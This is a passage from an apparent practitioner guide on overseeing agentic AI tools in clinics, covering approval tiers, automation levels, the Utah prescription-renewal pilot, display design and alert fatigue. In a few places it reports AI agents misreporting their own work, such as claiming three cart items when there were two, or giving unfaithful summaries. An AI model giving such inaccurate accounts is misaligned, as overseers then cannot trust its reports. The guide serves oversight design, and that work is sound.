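### Listing what the software can do

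The place to start is a list of actions rather than of tools, because one tool may take several actions that need different supervision. For each action, the list should give the trigger, the person who authorised it, the people who hear about it, and whether anyone can undo it. Part of the list for the hypothetical inbox tool might look like this:

| Action | Trigger | Who authorised it | Who hears about it | Can anyone undo it? |
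|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a message to another queue | Any new message | Medical director | Staff who work that queue | Yes, if they notice in time |
| Drafts a reply | Any new message or result | Medical director | The doctor | Yes |
| Sends the draft to the patient | 48 hours without a reply | Practice manager | Nobody | No |
| Books a follow-up test | None: the tool can't do this | Nobody | Nobody | Does not apply |

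Anyone filling in the row on sending would have had to write "nobody" beside an action that no one can undo, which is a good reason to stop and ask questions. The last row is there because doctors assume that the tool books tests. The software never proposes booking one, so an approval step can't correct that assumption, and the clinic has to correct it some other way.

The next step is to compare the list with the clinic's written policy. The policy might state that a clinician reviews every AI message, and staff might believe it, even though this is true only of drafts less than two days old. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends a similar exercise as a first project for hospitals. Staff list every tool that routes, submits, updates or schedules anything without approval of each action, then check what access each tool has and whether the existing controls match its autonomy. The guide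 attributes most mismatches to hospitals expanding pilot projects before updating their rules. Someone has to check the live settings, because a vendor's manual describes what the product can do, not how the clinic has set it up.

Many hospitals that list their AI tools will find some they did not know they had. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials who work on security and AI strategy in health care. It found that 28 per cent of health organisations had AI agents in production and another 44 per cent were piloting or testing them. Seventy-two per cent of respondents said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, the digital security company that commissioned the survey, stands to gain from worrying results, and "AI tools or agents" could also include a doctor's private use of a chatbot.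 Still, the Ontario hospital had never bought or approved Otter.ai, so a list based only on purchase records will be incomplete. It is worth asking staff what they use and promising not to punish them for the answer.

### Levels of automation

"Automatic" covers many arrangements, so a finer scale is useful. The best-known one, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without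 regard to people.

Approval before action is level 5. Review after action is level 7 if the clinician is reliably told what happened, and level 8 if she has to look for it herself. The 48-hour rule was nominally level 6, because the doctor had two days to edit or delete each draft before it was sent. But she didn't know she could do this, so for her the tool worked at level 8, and she would learn of a message only by opening the sent folder. An inventory should therefore record the level at which each action works for the clinician responsible, which may not be the level the vendor or manager intended.

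The 2000 paper also separates four functions that a system can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can have its own level of automation. A clinic might let the inbox tool read every laboratory result without asking anyone but still require a doctor to approve every message. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) summarise the argument as a case for choosing the level for each function rather than for the whole system. A single rule such as "a human is always in the loop" therefore gives a hospital little guidance.

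### A table of actions and approvals

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* offers a starting point for hospitals that want to assign controls to types of action:

| Type of action | Approval by a person | A way to shut the tool off |
|---|---|---|
| Read data in the health record | Not required | Not required |
| Route a message to a clinical queue | Optional | Recommended |
| Draft a message to a patient | Required | Recommended |
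| Ask an insurer to approve treatment | Optional if low-risk | Required |
| Update the problem list or medication list | Required for each action | Required |
| Place an order | Required for each action | Required |

The guide presents these tiers as examples for each hospital to adjust. They are based on judgement rather than on data about how often each type of action goes wrong.

Most of the table is sensible, but it has no row for sending a message without review, as happened with the potassium message. It covers only drafting a message, which a clinician must then approve. A message with clinical advice belongs in the same category as orders, since the patient may act on it at once. Optional approval for insurance requests is also doubtful, because without approval the insurer receives any error before a clinician can catch it. Routing can also cause harm. If the tool sends a message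 about chest pain to the billing queue, the patient may wait until Monday for advice.

### Approval before action or review after action

The guide accepts review after action only when staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve one by one, and a check will catch unusual actions before they do harm. High volume explains why a hospital would want to skip approval, but unlike the other two conditions, it doesn't make a dangerous action safer. If a tool proposes more dangerous actions than clinicians can properly approve, the hospital should have it propose fewer.

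An action is reversible only until somebody relies on it. A nurse can correct an entry in the medication list in seconds, but the correction doesn't undo a prescription that a doctor has already written based on that entry. Reviewing actions afterwards is therefore enough only if clinicians find mistakes before anyone relies on them. This can work well when a clinician checks the day's changes every evening and nobody will use them before morning, but it can't work for messages that patients read within minutes.

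When an action has effects outside the institution, there is usually less time to correct it, and correction is harder. A hospital can amend its own record, but it can only ask an insurer, a pharmacy or a patient to disregard something. The need for approval should also depend on the possible harm, including harm that is rare but severe. A reminder that the clinic has moved its car park cannot be unsent, but it does not need a doctor's approval because little harm is likely to result.

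A reasonable rule is to require approval before an action when an error could cause serious harm and someone might rely on it before the clinic finds it. Other actions can go ahead if a named person reviews them afterward by a set time. Without a named reviewer and a deadline, these reviews tend not to happen. The clinic should also measure how long it takes to find errors, because the rule depends on it. The potassium message needed approval under this rule because wrong advice about potassium can be dangerous, the patient could have read the message that evening, and the clinic had no plan for finding mistakes.

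### What users want to approve

One small experiment suggests that users make a similar distinction. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email. The tasks were to find a tuition deadline among mixed documents, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check which file to hand in as a final assignment. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

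Students trusted the agent less with the email (3.10 on average) than with the other tasks (3.80 to 3.95), and they more strongly wanted it to ask before acting (4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85). OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to anyone first. All 20 students raised this, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

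*Assistant or Actor?* calls this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job adequately but regrets that it acted without asking. Unlike automation surprise, it can occur even when the user knew exactly what the agent would do. The study also found ordinary surprises. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned it.

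High stakes alone did not make the students want to approve an action first. The assignment check had the highest stakes of the five tasks but the lowest rating for wanting approval, 2.40, probably because the agent only named a file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues think the students reacted differently to the email because it was irreversible and another person would see it, but they concede that the two tasks differed in other ways. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect weaker work.

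The result is only weak evidence about clinicians. The students used invented documents and a test account, did the tasks in the same order, and tried only one agent, in a version that showed no previews. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users with real accounts to be even more cautious. That may be true for a single email, but a doctor with eighty messages has reason to want more control because of professional liability and less because of the workload, and the study can't show which would matter more. It also measured how much people wanted to approve an action, but not how well they would do it.

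### Why approval can fail

Clinicians miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one physician addressed all four.

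The errors weren't all subtle. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that last error. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

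At least 65 per cent of the physicians missed any given error, but only 35 to 45 per cent sent the draft unedited. So for any given faulty draft, at least a fifth of them made edits and still left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful.

The simulation was small and used fictitious patients, and doctors who know a patient might notice more errors. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which is probably a higher share than in ordinary use, and people find it harder to stay alert for rarer errors. Automation bias is one likely explanation for the misses, and the researchers also suggest workload and burnout.

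*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. This is compatible with the simulation's worse results, since clinicians can edit a draft without finding what is wrong with it. Careful editing also takes time the software was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a patient portal in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts could leave physicians with more editing. A clinic that bought the tool to save time will then be tempted to hurry the approvals.

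### Making approval more than a click

UC San Diego Health built its message tool without a "send now" button, so clinicians must either edit the draft or start a blank reply, as its chief medical officer, Christopher Longhurst, explains in HealthITAnalytics' *Will Clinicians Become Dependent on Artificial Intelligence Tools?* This is easy to do and probably does some good, because it stops clinicians from approving a message from a list without opening it. But a doctor can still open the editor, change one word, and send the rest unread. The article reports no test of whether the design catches more errors, and the physicians who edited faulty drafts in the simulation give reason to doubt that it does.

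*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, collects a much longer list of remedies but tests none of them. Two are new, so there is no record of how well they work: watching whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. The others draw on earlier research into automation and human-computer interaction, which gives them some support, but the paper reports no trial in which clinicians approved an agent's actions.

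One remedy with earlier research behind it is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the software's. A doctor might note "repeat in two weeks" on a potassium result and only then open the draft. This guards against her being drawn towards the first answer she reads. But it takes longer, and the paper cites early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. It would suit a few serious decisions a day better than a whole inbox.

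Another way to test approval is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, as Biro and colleagues did. This is the most direct measure of whether approval works, and a clinic could do it in a training copy of the record. In the live system, the software would have to hold back every planted message even after a doctor approved it. If that safeguard failed, a patient would receive dangerous advice that the clinic had planted.

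Clinics can also track how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject a proposal. The paper cites a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of alert fatigue in clinical decision support, so the idea has at least some basis in clinical research. However, the figures are easy to misuse. The paper warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. For example, doctors who are expected to reject 5 per cent of drafts will reject that many even if fewer have errors.

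The paper also suggests grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together. This could help a doctor notice that a message and an order contradict each other, but it could equally repeat the problem of the order hidden beneath a reply. It is more straightforward to give reviewers breaks, rotate them, add a second reviewer for serious actions, or choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving quickly, though a small practice may have no such person. A clinic should first remove approvals that serve no purpose, because they take attention away from the important ones.

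### What approval costs in time and errors

To see what is at stake in requiring fewer approvals, suppose the software at a large clinic proposes 600 actions a day, and 12 of them (2 per cent) are wrong. If clinicians spend 15 seconds reviewing each action, they spend 2.5 hours a day in total. If they catch 60 per cent of the errors, or about seven, the other five take effect.

Suppose instead that they approve only the 60 irreversible actions and spend a minute on each, which takes one hour. If errors are spread evenly, on an average day 1.2 of these 60 actions are wrong, as are 10.8 of the other 540, which now take effect without approval. Assume that the longer look raises the catch rate to 90 per cent. The clinic could stop there, or it could use the 90 minutes it has saved to review the 540 actions later the same day, at ten seconds each. Assume that this quick review finds half of the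 errors.

| Arrangement | Time a day | Irreversible errors that take effect | Reversible errors that take effect | Reversible errors left at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 600 | 2.5 hours | 0.48 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Approve 60, ignore the rest | 1 hour | 0.12 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Approve 60, review the rest later | 2.5 hours | 0.12 | 10.8 | 5.4 |

Requiring a clinician's approval only for irreversible actions cuts irreversible errors from about one every two days to one every eight, but two and a half times as many reversible errors take effect. If nobody looks for the reversible errors, 54 build up in a five-day week, and some will become irreversible as other people rely on them.

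Whether selective approval is worthwhile depends on how much worse an irreversible error is than a reversible one. Selective approval prevents 0.36 more irreversible errors a day. If the clinic ignores the other actions, it ends each day with 6.48 more reversible errors than it would have had without the change, so an irreversible error must be at least 18 times as bad to justify the change (6.48 divided by 0.36). If the clinic reviews those actions later, the difference is only 1.08 and the threshold falls to three times as bad. That threshold is slightly too low, because the errors that the later review corrects are in the record for some hours first.

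The result depends on the assumptions. If clinicians catch no more errors in a minute than in 15 seconds, selective approval saves time but prevents no additional irreversible errors. The 60 per cent catch rate is also optimistic, since physicians in the simulation caught about a third of errors. At that rate, a clinician who approved every action would miss eight of the 12 daily errors. The 2 per cent error rate is a guess. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reported that 7 per cent of replies drafted by GPT-4, a model several generations old, would have been unsafe if sent unedited. A clinic should put its own figures into the table before relying on it, though the catch rate is the figure it is least likely to know.

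### Withdrawing approval in stages in Utah

A regulator can require approval before action at first, then relax the requirement as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The system may not start new prescriptions, change treatment or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

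According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers the staged review one of the pilot's meaningful safeguards. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), however, complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins.

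It is hard to decide what counts as showing it. Doctronic's safety protocol, part of the agreement, lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no threshold for any of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the early results in August 2026, seven months into the pilot and still in its first phase. The system had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. When the system declined to renew, physicians agreed 69 per cent of the time and thought it overcautious in the rest.

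These figures are encouraging, but they come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. The 97 per cent figure is lenient because one physician's approval outweighs another's doubts. The physicians also judged the renewals using information that the AI system had gathered. If they saw its recommendation before deciding, the agreement rate partly measures their willingness to go along with it, which the draft-reply simulation suggests can be considerable. Using that rate to justify removing the physicians would be circular. The rate would be much better evidence if some of them decided without seeing the recommendation.

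The patient numbers are also small. Even if 250 renewals in a row contained no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The next 1,000 patients would narrow that uncertainty considerably if physicians review all of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, which conflicts with the agreement.

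Utah has also adjusted the controls by drug, which is closer to matching approval to the action. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in May that Doctronic remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from its list of about 190 medicines. For two blood thinners and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a physician's visit at about 90 days, and further physician review twice a year. Any worrying answer would send the request to a physician.

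The later phases of the pilot may face a legal obstacle whatever its results. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, the law professor Sara Gerke argues that federal law appears to require a licensed human to authorise a refill. The FDA had taken no action against the pilot when she spoke.

Patients must consent to the pilot, and pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system, but the safety protocol has no step for notifying the doctor who normally treats the patient. For automation surprise, this is the most important omission. The agreement also exempts the AI system from a telehealth rule about keeping medical records and making them available to patients.

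Suppose a doctor stops a patient's blood pressure tablets in March because the patient's kidney function has worsened. In April the patient finds the old bottle, photographs the label and asks for a renewal. The system checks a national database of prescriptions and asks about recent changes in the patient's health. Either step might reveal the problem, but both will miss it if the patient has forgotten the conversation with the doctor and the database still lists the prescription as active. The doctor finds out in June, when the patient mentions still taking the tablets. The state's memorandum recognises that a doctor may have stopped a drug that still looks active in dispensing data.

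The office's remedy is for Doctronic to encourage patients to share their existing record or book a free telehealth appointment, and to note their reasons if they decline. The office decided against making this compulsory, partly because about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to renewals. It also argued that the list of medicines already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Sharing the record would give the AI system information about the doctor's care, but the doctor still wouldn't be told what the system had done. Automatically notifying the doctor would fix that for most patients without preventing those who have no regular doctor from getting renewals.

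## Showing clinicians what the software has done and will do next

Notifying a doctor about an automatic prescription renewal only helps if she notices and understands the message. If it goes to a folder she never opens, the clinic can say it informed her, but she will be just as surprised later to find the patient still taking the tablets.

### Why people miss data that is there

The inbox tool in the potassium case had this problem. Observability depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning from data, so a log of 400 accurate entries provides little observability if a doctor must read them all to find the one that matters. Woods and Sarter propose judging a display by a demanding standard, whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for or expecting. The tool's folder of sent messages fails this test because only a doctor who already suspected something would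 open the folder.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) gives an example from the explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft. The mission controller responsible for the oxygen supply was watching a screen of 54 changing numbers. One of them, the pressure in an oxygen tank, went from 996 pounds per square inch to 1,008 and then down to 19 within about four seconds, and nobody noticed. The controller later saw that the tank had lost its pressure, but by then many other readings were abnormal too, and the team took 54 minutes to work out that there had been an explosion. A graph of the pressure would have shown a sudden drop, although it is easier to know which of the 54 numbers to plot after the event.

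### Three requirements for feedback

Woods and Sarter proposed three goals for new displays of automation, as unproven targets for designers to build toward and test.

The first requirement is to show changes and events as well as the current state. The "Auto-send" label shows only the current state. A doctor who last looked at noon needs to know what has changed since then, so her inbox might open with "3 drafts have switched to automatic sending since you last looked".

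A display should also show what will happen next, and when. "Goes to the patient at 6 pm today unless you stop it" is longer than "Auto-send", but a doctor can act on it without knowing the tool's modes. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a similar Boeing design, which did away with modes whose rules pilots had to memorise and instead showed what the aircraft would do, with indications such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". It had only seven modes, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. A clinic, too, may gain more by removing a mode than by labelling it better. If the inbox tool could only draft messages, nobody would need to track which ones it was about to send.

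The third requirement is that users can spot something abnormal at a glance, without having to read and combine separate items. Woods and Sarter point to the cockpit's moving map as a model, since it shows the aircraft's position and route in one picture. In medicine, the equivalent might be a timeline with a bar for each of a patient's medicines and a mark wherever software has made a change. A doctor would probably notice a gap in the bar for a blood thinner sooner than a line missing from a list.

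This is harder in medicine than it sounds, because the same gap may be dangerous for one patient and planned for another who is about to have surgery. Woods and colleagues point out that colouring an item red shows that something is wrong, but not what it is being compared with. The timeline would therefore also need to show the plan, for example "stop three days before surgery, restart the day after".

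### What pilots noticed

A missing indication works badly as a warning, as Sarter and Woods saw in a simulator study of 20 pilots. The experimenters cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indications disappeared from a display that the pilots were looking at directly, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice, though the observers did not time this precisely. A medicine that software has deleted from a list is similarly easy to miss, because the remaining list looks complete.

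Drawing attention to a change helps, but not reliably. Some Boeing displays briefly show a green box around a mode indication that has just changed. Boeing's researchers found that pilots still missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes, according to Rosenkrans. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered changes, which the pilots had not asked for, in the mode controlling the aircraft's climb or descent. The display announced each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

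An eye-tracking experiment with 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots examined whether pilots were failing to look at mode indications or failing to understand what they saw. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Pilots from two American airlines flew for an hour in a simulator, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and took a test of their mental models afterwards. At three points the researchers artificially altered a mode indication to see whether the pilot would notice. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) reported that the pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the mode indications. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves, and often missed automatic changes. In other cases they saw an indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

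Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, warn that looking at an indication may not make a person aware of it or able to understand it. A hospital's read receipt showing that a doctor opened a notice at 10:42 is therefore weak evidence that she knew what the software was going to do.

*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) describes a full simulation of flights on the Airbus A320, a more advanced aircraft, in which automation surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation was more autonomous and its parts more closely linked.

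The percentages from these experiments don't predict how much clinicians will miss. Researchers filled the flights with events chosen to cause trouble. Pilots also have the display in front of them for the whole flight, while a doctor may not open a given patient's record for months, which probably makes it harder for the doctor to notice what the software has done.

### What happened in operating rooms

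Hospital researchers found related problems in the 1990s with much simpler machines. Cook, Moll van Charante and their colleagues studied an automatic infusion device for heart surgery after several incidents in which it gave a patient a drug when it was supposed to be off. Woods and colleagues summarise these studies.

The device counted drops of fluid and adjusted the flow to match a target. It had three buttons and a small screen for messages and the target rate, so an anaesthetist could see how much the device was supposed to deliver but had little sign of how much it was delivering. In the incidents, a wrongly assembled or malfunctioning device let through large amounts of powerful heart and blood pressure drugs. The anaesthetists believed the device was delivering nothing, so they did not suspect it and treated the changes in the patients' condition by other means. No patient was harmed.

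The device sounded alarms often, and most often when the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine and the anaesthetist was busiest. The same fault could produce several different messages, and after a run of alarms it was very hard to tell whether any drug had flowed between them.

In *Users as designers*, Obradovich and Woods (1996) found much the same in another infusion device, which gave the drug terbutaline to women in preterm labour. They interviewed nurses and tested how the device behaved under different conditions. It had several modes that were hard to tell apart, which caused mode errors. Its alarms were ambiguous, and it gave poor feedback about what it was doing. Users had developed their own ways of guarding against mistakes.

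A third study, *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (Cook and Woods, 1996), followed the introduction of a computerised monitoring system for heart surgery, which combined separate monitors into one screen with windows and menus. Cook and Woods observed 22 anaesthesia procedures and found that the extra work of operating the system tended to pile up when the physicians were already busiest. The physicians adapted both the system and their own routines. According to Woods and colleagues, they settled on one fixed layout and tried to leave any adjustments for quiet periods, so much of the flexibility that the designers had provided went unused. A page of agent activity that takes four clicks to reach would probably also go unused in a busy clinic.

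These hospital studies give the three requirements some basis in medicine. They are good evidence that poor feedback causes surprises, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because they mostly describe how people coped with bad designs.

### Tests of displays for AI agents

Many AI agents record every step they take, which leaves the reader with too much to review. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined records from 96 web tasks, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three mattered for checking the answer. The researchers built a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters in place. In a trial with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort needed for the tasks that participants completed correctly. But it also missed about 14 per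 cent of the pages that people had judged important. A similar tool for medical records could miss the page that lists a patient's allergies.

Speed is the most consistent benefit. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, and a new display cut their average time per question from 145 seconds to 90.

Accuracy has been harder to improve. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that listed its actions as it worked. When the task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family's visits to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers tried several ways of summarising the agent's work, then built a display that set out the task's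 requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

This makes it hard to interpret a study that did involve physicians. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that physicians trusted an AI system more when they could see it using tools. More trust is good if the system deserves it, but the study did not measure whether the physicians caught more mistakes. The researchers had to use an older model, GPT-o3, because newer ones hid these steps from the user. A hospital may therefore be unable to show its clinicians what an agent is doing unless it asks the vendor for that information before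 buying.

Researchers also disagree about when people should check an agent's work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that lets users inspect and change each step as it happens. Sixteen people compared it with an ordinary agent and caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. The researchers concluded that oversight depends on taking part in decisions, and that better review afterwards is no substitute. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that people delegate work so that they don't have to watch it, and designers should therefore make checking afterwards easier.

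In a clinic, whether a doctor can reasonably take part depends on the action. It is reasonable for a change to a patient's blood thinner, but not for the routing of every message. None of these web and spreadsheet tests reproduced the conditions of a clinic, where a doctor may have a patient in the room and another waiting.

### Previews and cancellation periods

A preview shows the clinician exactly what the software is about to do, and the software acts only if she agrees. This prevents actions she did not intend, such as sending a message in her name that she has never seen. Pochampally and colleagues concluded from their study of students that previews matter most when an agent moves from preparing to acting. They recommend making the two look different by showing analysis as text and putting a preview and a confirmation step before an action.

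Previews take time to produce and read. They also work poorly when each step depends on the result of the one before, because the software can't yet show what the later steps will be. A clinician may also approve a preview without reading it, as physicians did with faulty drafts. Even a clinician who reads the preview may miss an error if it contains the agent's description of the action instead of the action itself, since "Sends follow-up advice about potassium" could describe a good message or a dangerous one.

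A preview of an order could include the reasons for it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option, so that a clinician can approve, change or reject the proposed order. The evaluation used past cases, so it does not show whether clinicians would read the record or change their decisions because of it.

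A cancellation period delays an action for a set time so that someone can stop it. It is most useful for slips that people notice immediately, such as saving the wrong version of a summary. The delay hardly matters for a routine message but could matter a great deal for an urgent referral.

A cancellation period is useless if the doctor does not know it has started, as with the 48-hour rule, or if it lasts ten minutes and starts after she has gone home. The period should therefore start only when someone who can cancel the action has seen that it is planned. The clinic must also decide what happens if nobody responds. For a car park reminder, the software can go ahead. For anything that needs a doctor's approval, the proposal should expire or pass to another doctor, because silence may only mean that nobody was there.

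### Labels that name the agent and a person

A label on each entry or message should name the software that acted and the person who authorised it. For the potassium message, it might read, "Sent automatically by the inbox tool under a rule approved by the practice manager. No clinician read this message." That would stop a colleague from mistaking the message for the doctor's own judgement. The doctor would also have learned from it on Thursday what had happened and whom to ask about it.

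Some clinics will be uncomfortable telling patients that no clinician read a message, because patients may trust it less and managers may not want their names on it. A clinic that is unwilling to say this should probably have a clinician read the message.

Labels can mislead. If the agent works under a doctor's login, the label may name a doctor who never saw the entry. "Reviewed by" may mean only that someone clicked a button. The label can also disappear when a colleague copies the text into a letter or when the entry moves to another hospital's system. A short label cannot hold everything an investigator needs, so it should link to the full entry in the audit log.

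Labels and confirmations should also match what is in the record. In one test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering a pizza reported that it had added three items to the online cart. The participant believed the report, but the cart contained only two. Clinical software can avoid this by reading the saved entry back from the record before it displays "done".

### Summaries and immediate notices

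A summary at login lists what the software has done for a clinician's patients since she last logged in. It shortens the detection delay for actions that can safely wait a few hours. Reading it takes a minute or two when she would rather start work, and it is useless to someone who does not log in for a week.

The software should build the summary from saved entries, with the most serious actions at the top. It should also list actions the clinician might expect but that have not happened, such as "Repeat potassium: no test booked". Asking the agent to write the summary is easiest but risky. Zhang and colleagues note that summaries written by language models may not faithfully describe what the models did. An agent that has failed to apply a filter, for example, may still report that it found the best result.

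At shift change, the incoming clinician also needs to know what the software will do during her shift. Suppose an agent will send a discharge letter at 9 pm unless someone stops it. A nurse who starts at 7 pm can stop it if the handover summary includes it. The outgoing nurse may not think to mention the letter, since it hasn't been sent yet.

An immediate notice, rather than a summary, makes sense when someone must respond before the next scheduled review, and it should specify what the person needs to do and by when. Aviation specialists have a useful principle for timing alerts, called "bark before bite". The FAA's guidance, as Rosenkrans describes it, suggests an alert while the autopilot is still in control but working unusually hard, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects. Similarly, an agent that cannot match a new prescription to the patient's record should alert someone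 while the pharmacy is still open, rather than keep trying until it closes.

Immediate notices interrupt people and can cause mistakes in whatever they were doing. The notices also fail if they go to someone who is asleep or on leave. The software therefore needs to send them to someone on duty, prompt that person to accept the task, and try someone else if there is no reply.

### When notices become the problem

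Woods and Sarter warn against adding a new indication for each problem as it arises, because each one seems reasonable but together they make it harder to find what matters. A clinic that has had a surprise will be tempted to do this by adding a notice for every action. Woods and Sarter list excessive voice alerts, frequent false alarms, and warnings that distract people from something more serious. The infusion device in heart surgery had most of these problems, and its many alarms still left the anaesthetists unsure whether it was delivering a drug.

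Suppose ten doctors work at the hypothetical clinic whose software proposes 600 actions a day, 12 of them wrong. If every action produces a notice, each doctor gets 60 a day, and about one of them concerns an error. At ten seconds each, the notices take only ten minutes in total, but they interrupt her 60 times, and 49 out of 50 need nothing from her. She will learn to dismiss them, and it would be unfair to blame her for dismissing one that concerns an error.

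Suppose instead that only ten actions a day are urgent enough for an immediate notice, and the rest go into summaries. Each doctor then gets about one interruption a day. The weak point is the rule that decides what is urgent, because if it classes an urgent action as routine, nobody will see that action until the next summary. Someone should regularly check a sample of the actions classed as routine for any that should have interrupted a doctor.

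A clinic should treat excessive notification like any other safety problem. It should count the notices each person receives and how many lead to a response, and give someone the authority to remove those that don't. A notice with a low response rate may still be useful, since a rare warning about a dangerous drug may be worth many false alarms. Even then, the clinic should try to make the warning more precise before accepting the false alarms.

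### A medication list after discharge

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to update its medication lists from hospital discharge letters. One of Dr Shah's patients goes home on Friday 5 June after treatment for a bleeding stomach ulcer. The letter stops aspirin and starts pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. The patient also takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke, and the letter says to "hold" it for seven days. The agent wrongly treats "hold" as "stop".

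Before anything changes, Dr Shah sees this preview:

| Medicine | Clinic's list now | Hospital's letter | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban | Active | "Hold for 7 days" | Remove |
| Aspirin | Active | "Stop" | Remove |
| Pantoprazole | Not listed | "Start, for 8 weeks" | Add until 31 July |
| Five other medicines | Active | No change | None |

The preview puts the riskiest change at the top, with the hospital's words beside the proposal, so Dr Shah has a fair chance of noticing that "hold" and "remove" don't match. If it showed only the new list, she might not notice that apixaban was missing, just as some pilots didn't notice that the glideslope had vanished. She changes the proposal to "on hold until 12 June" and approves all three changes.

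The screen now shows "Updating the clinic's list in 2 minutes" and a cancel button. When the time is up, the software makes all three changes together or none of them, because a half-updated list could mislead people more than an old one. It then reads the list back from the record and shows Dr Shah the result. If the update failed, she sees at once that the old list is still in place.

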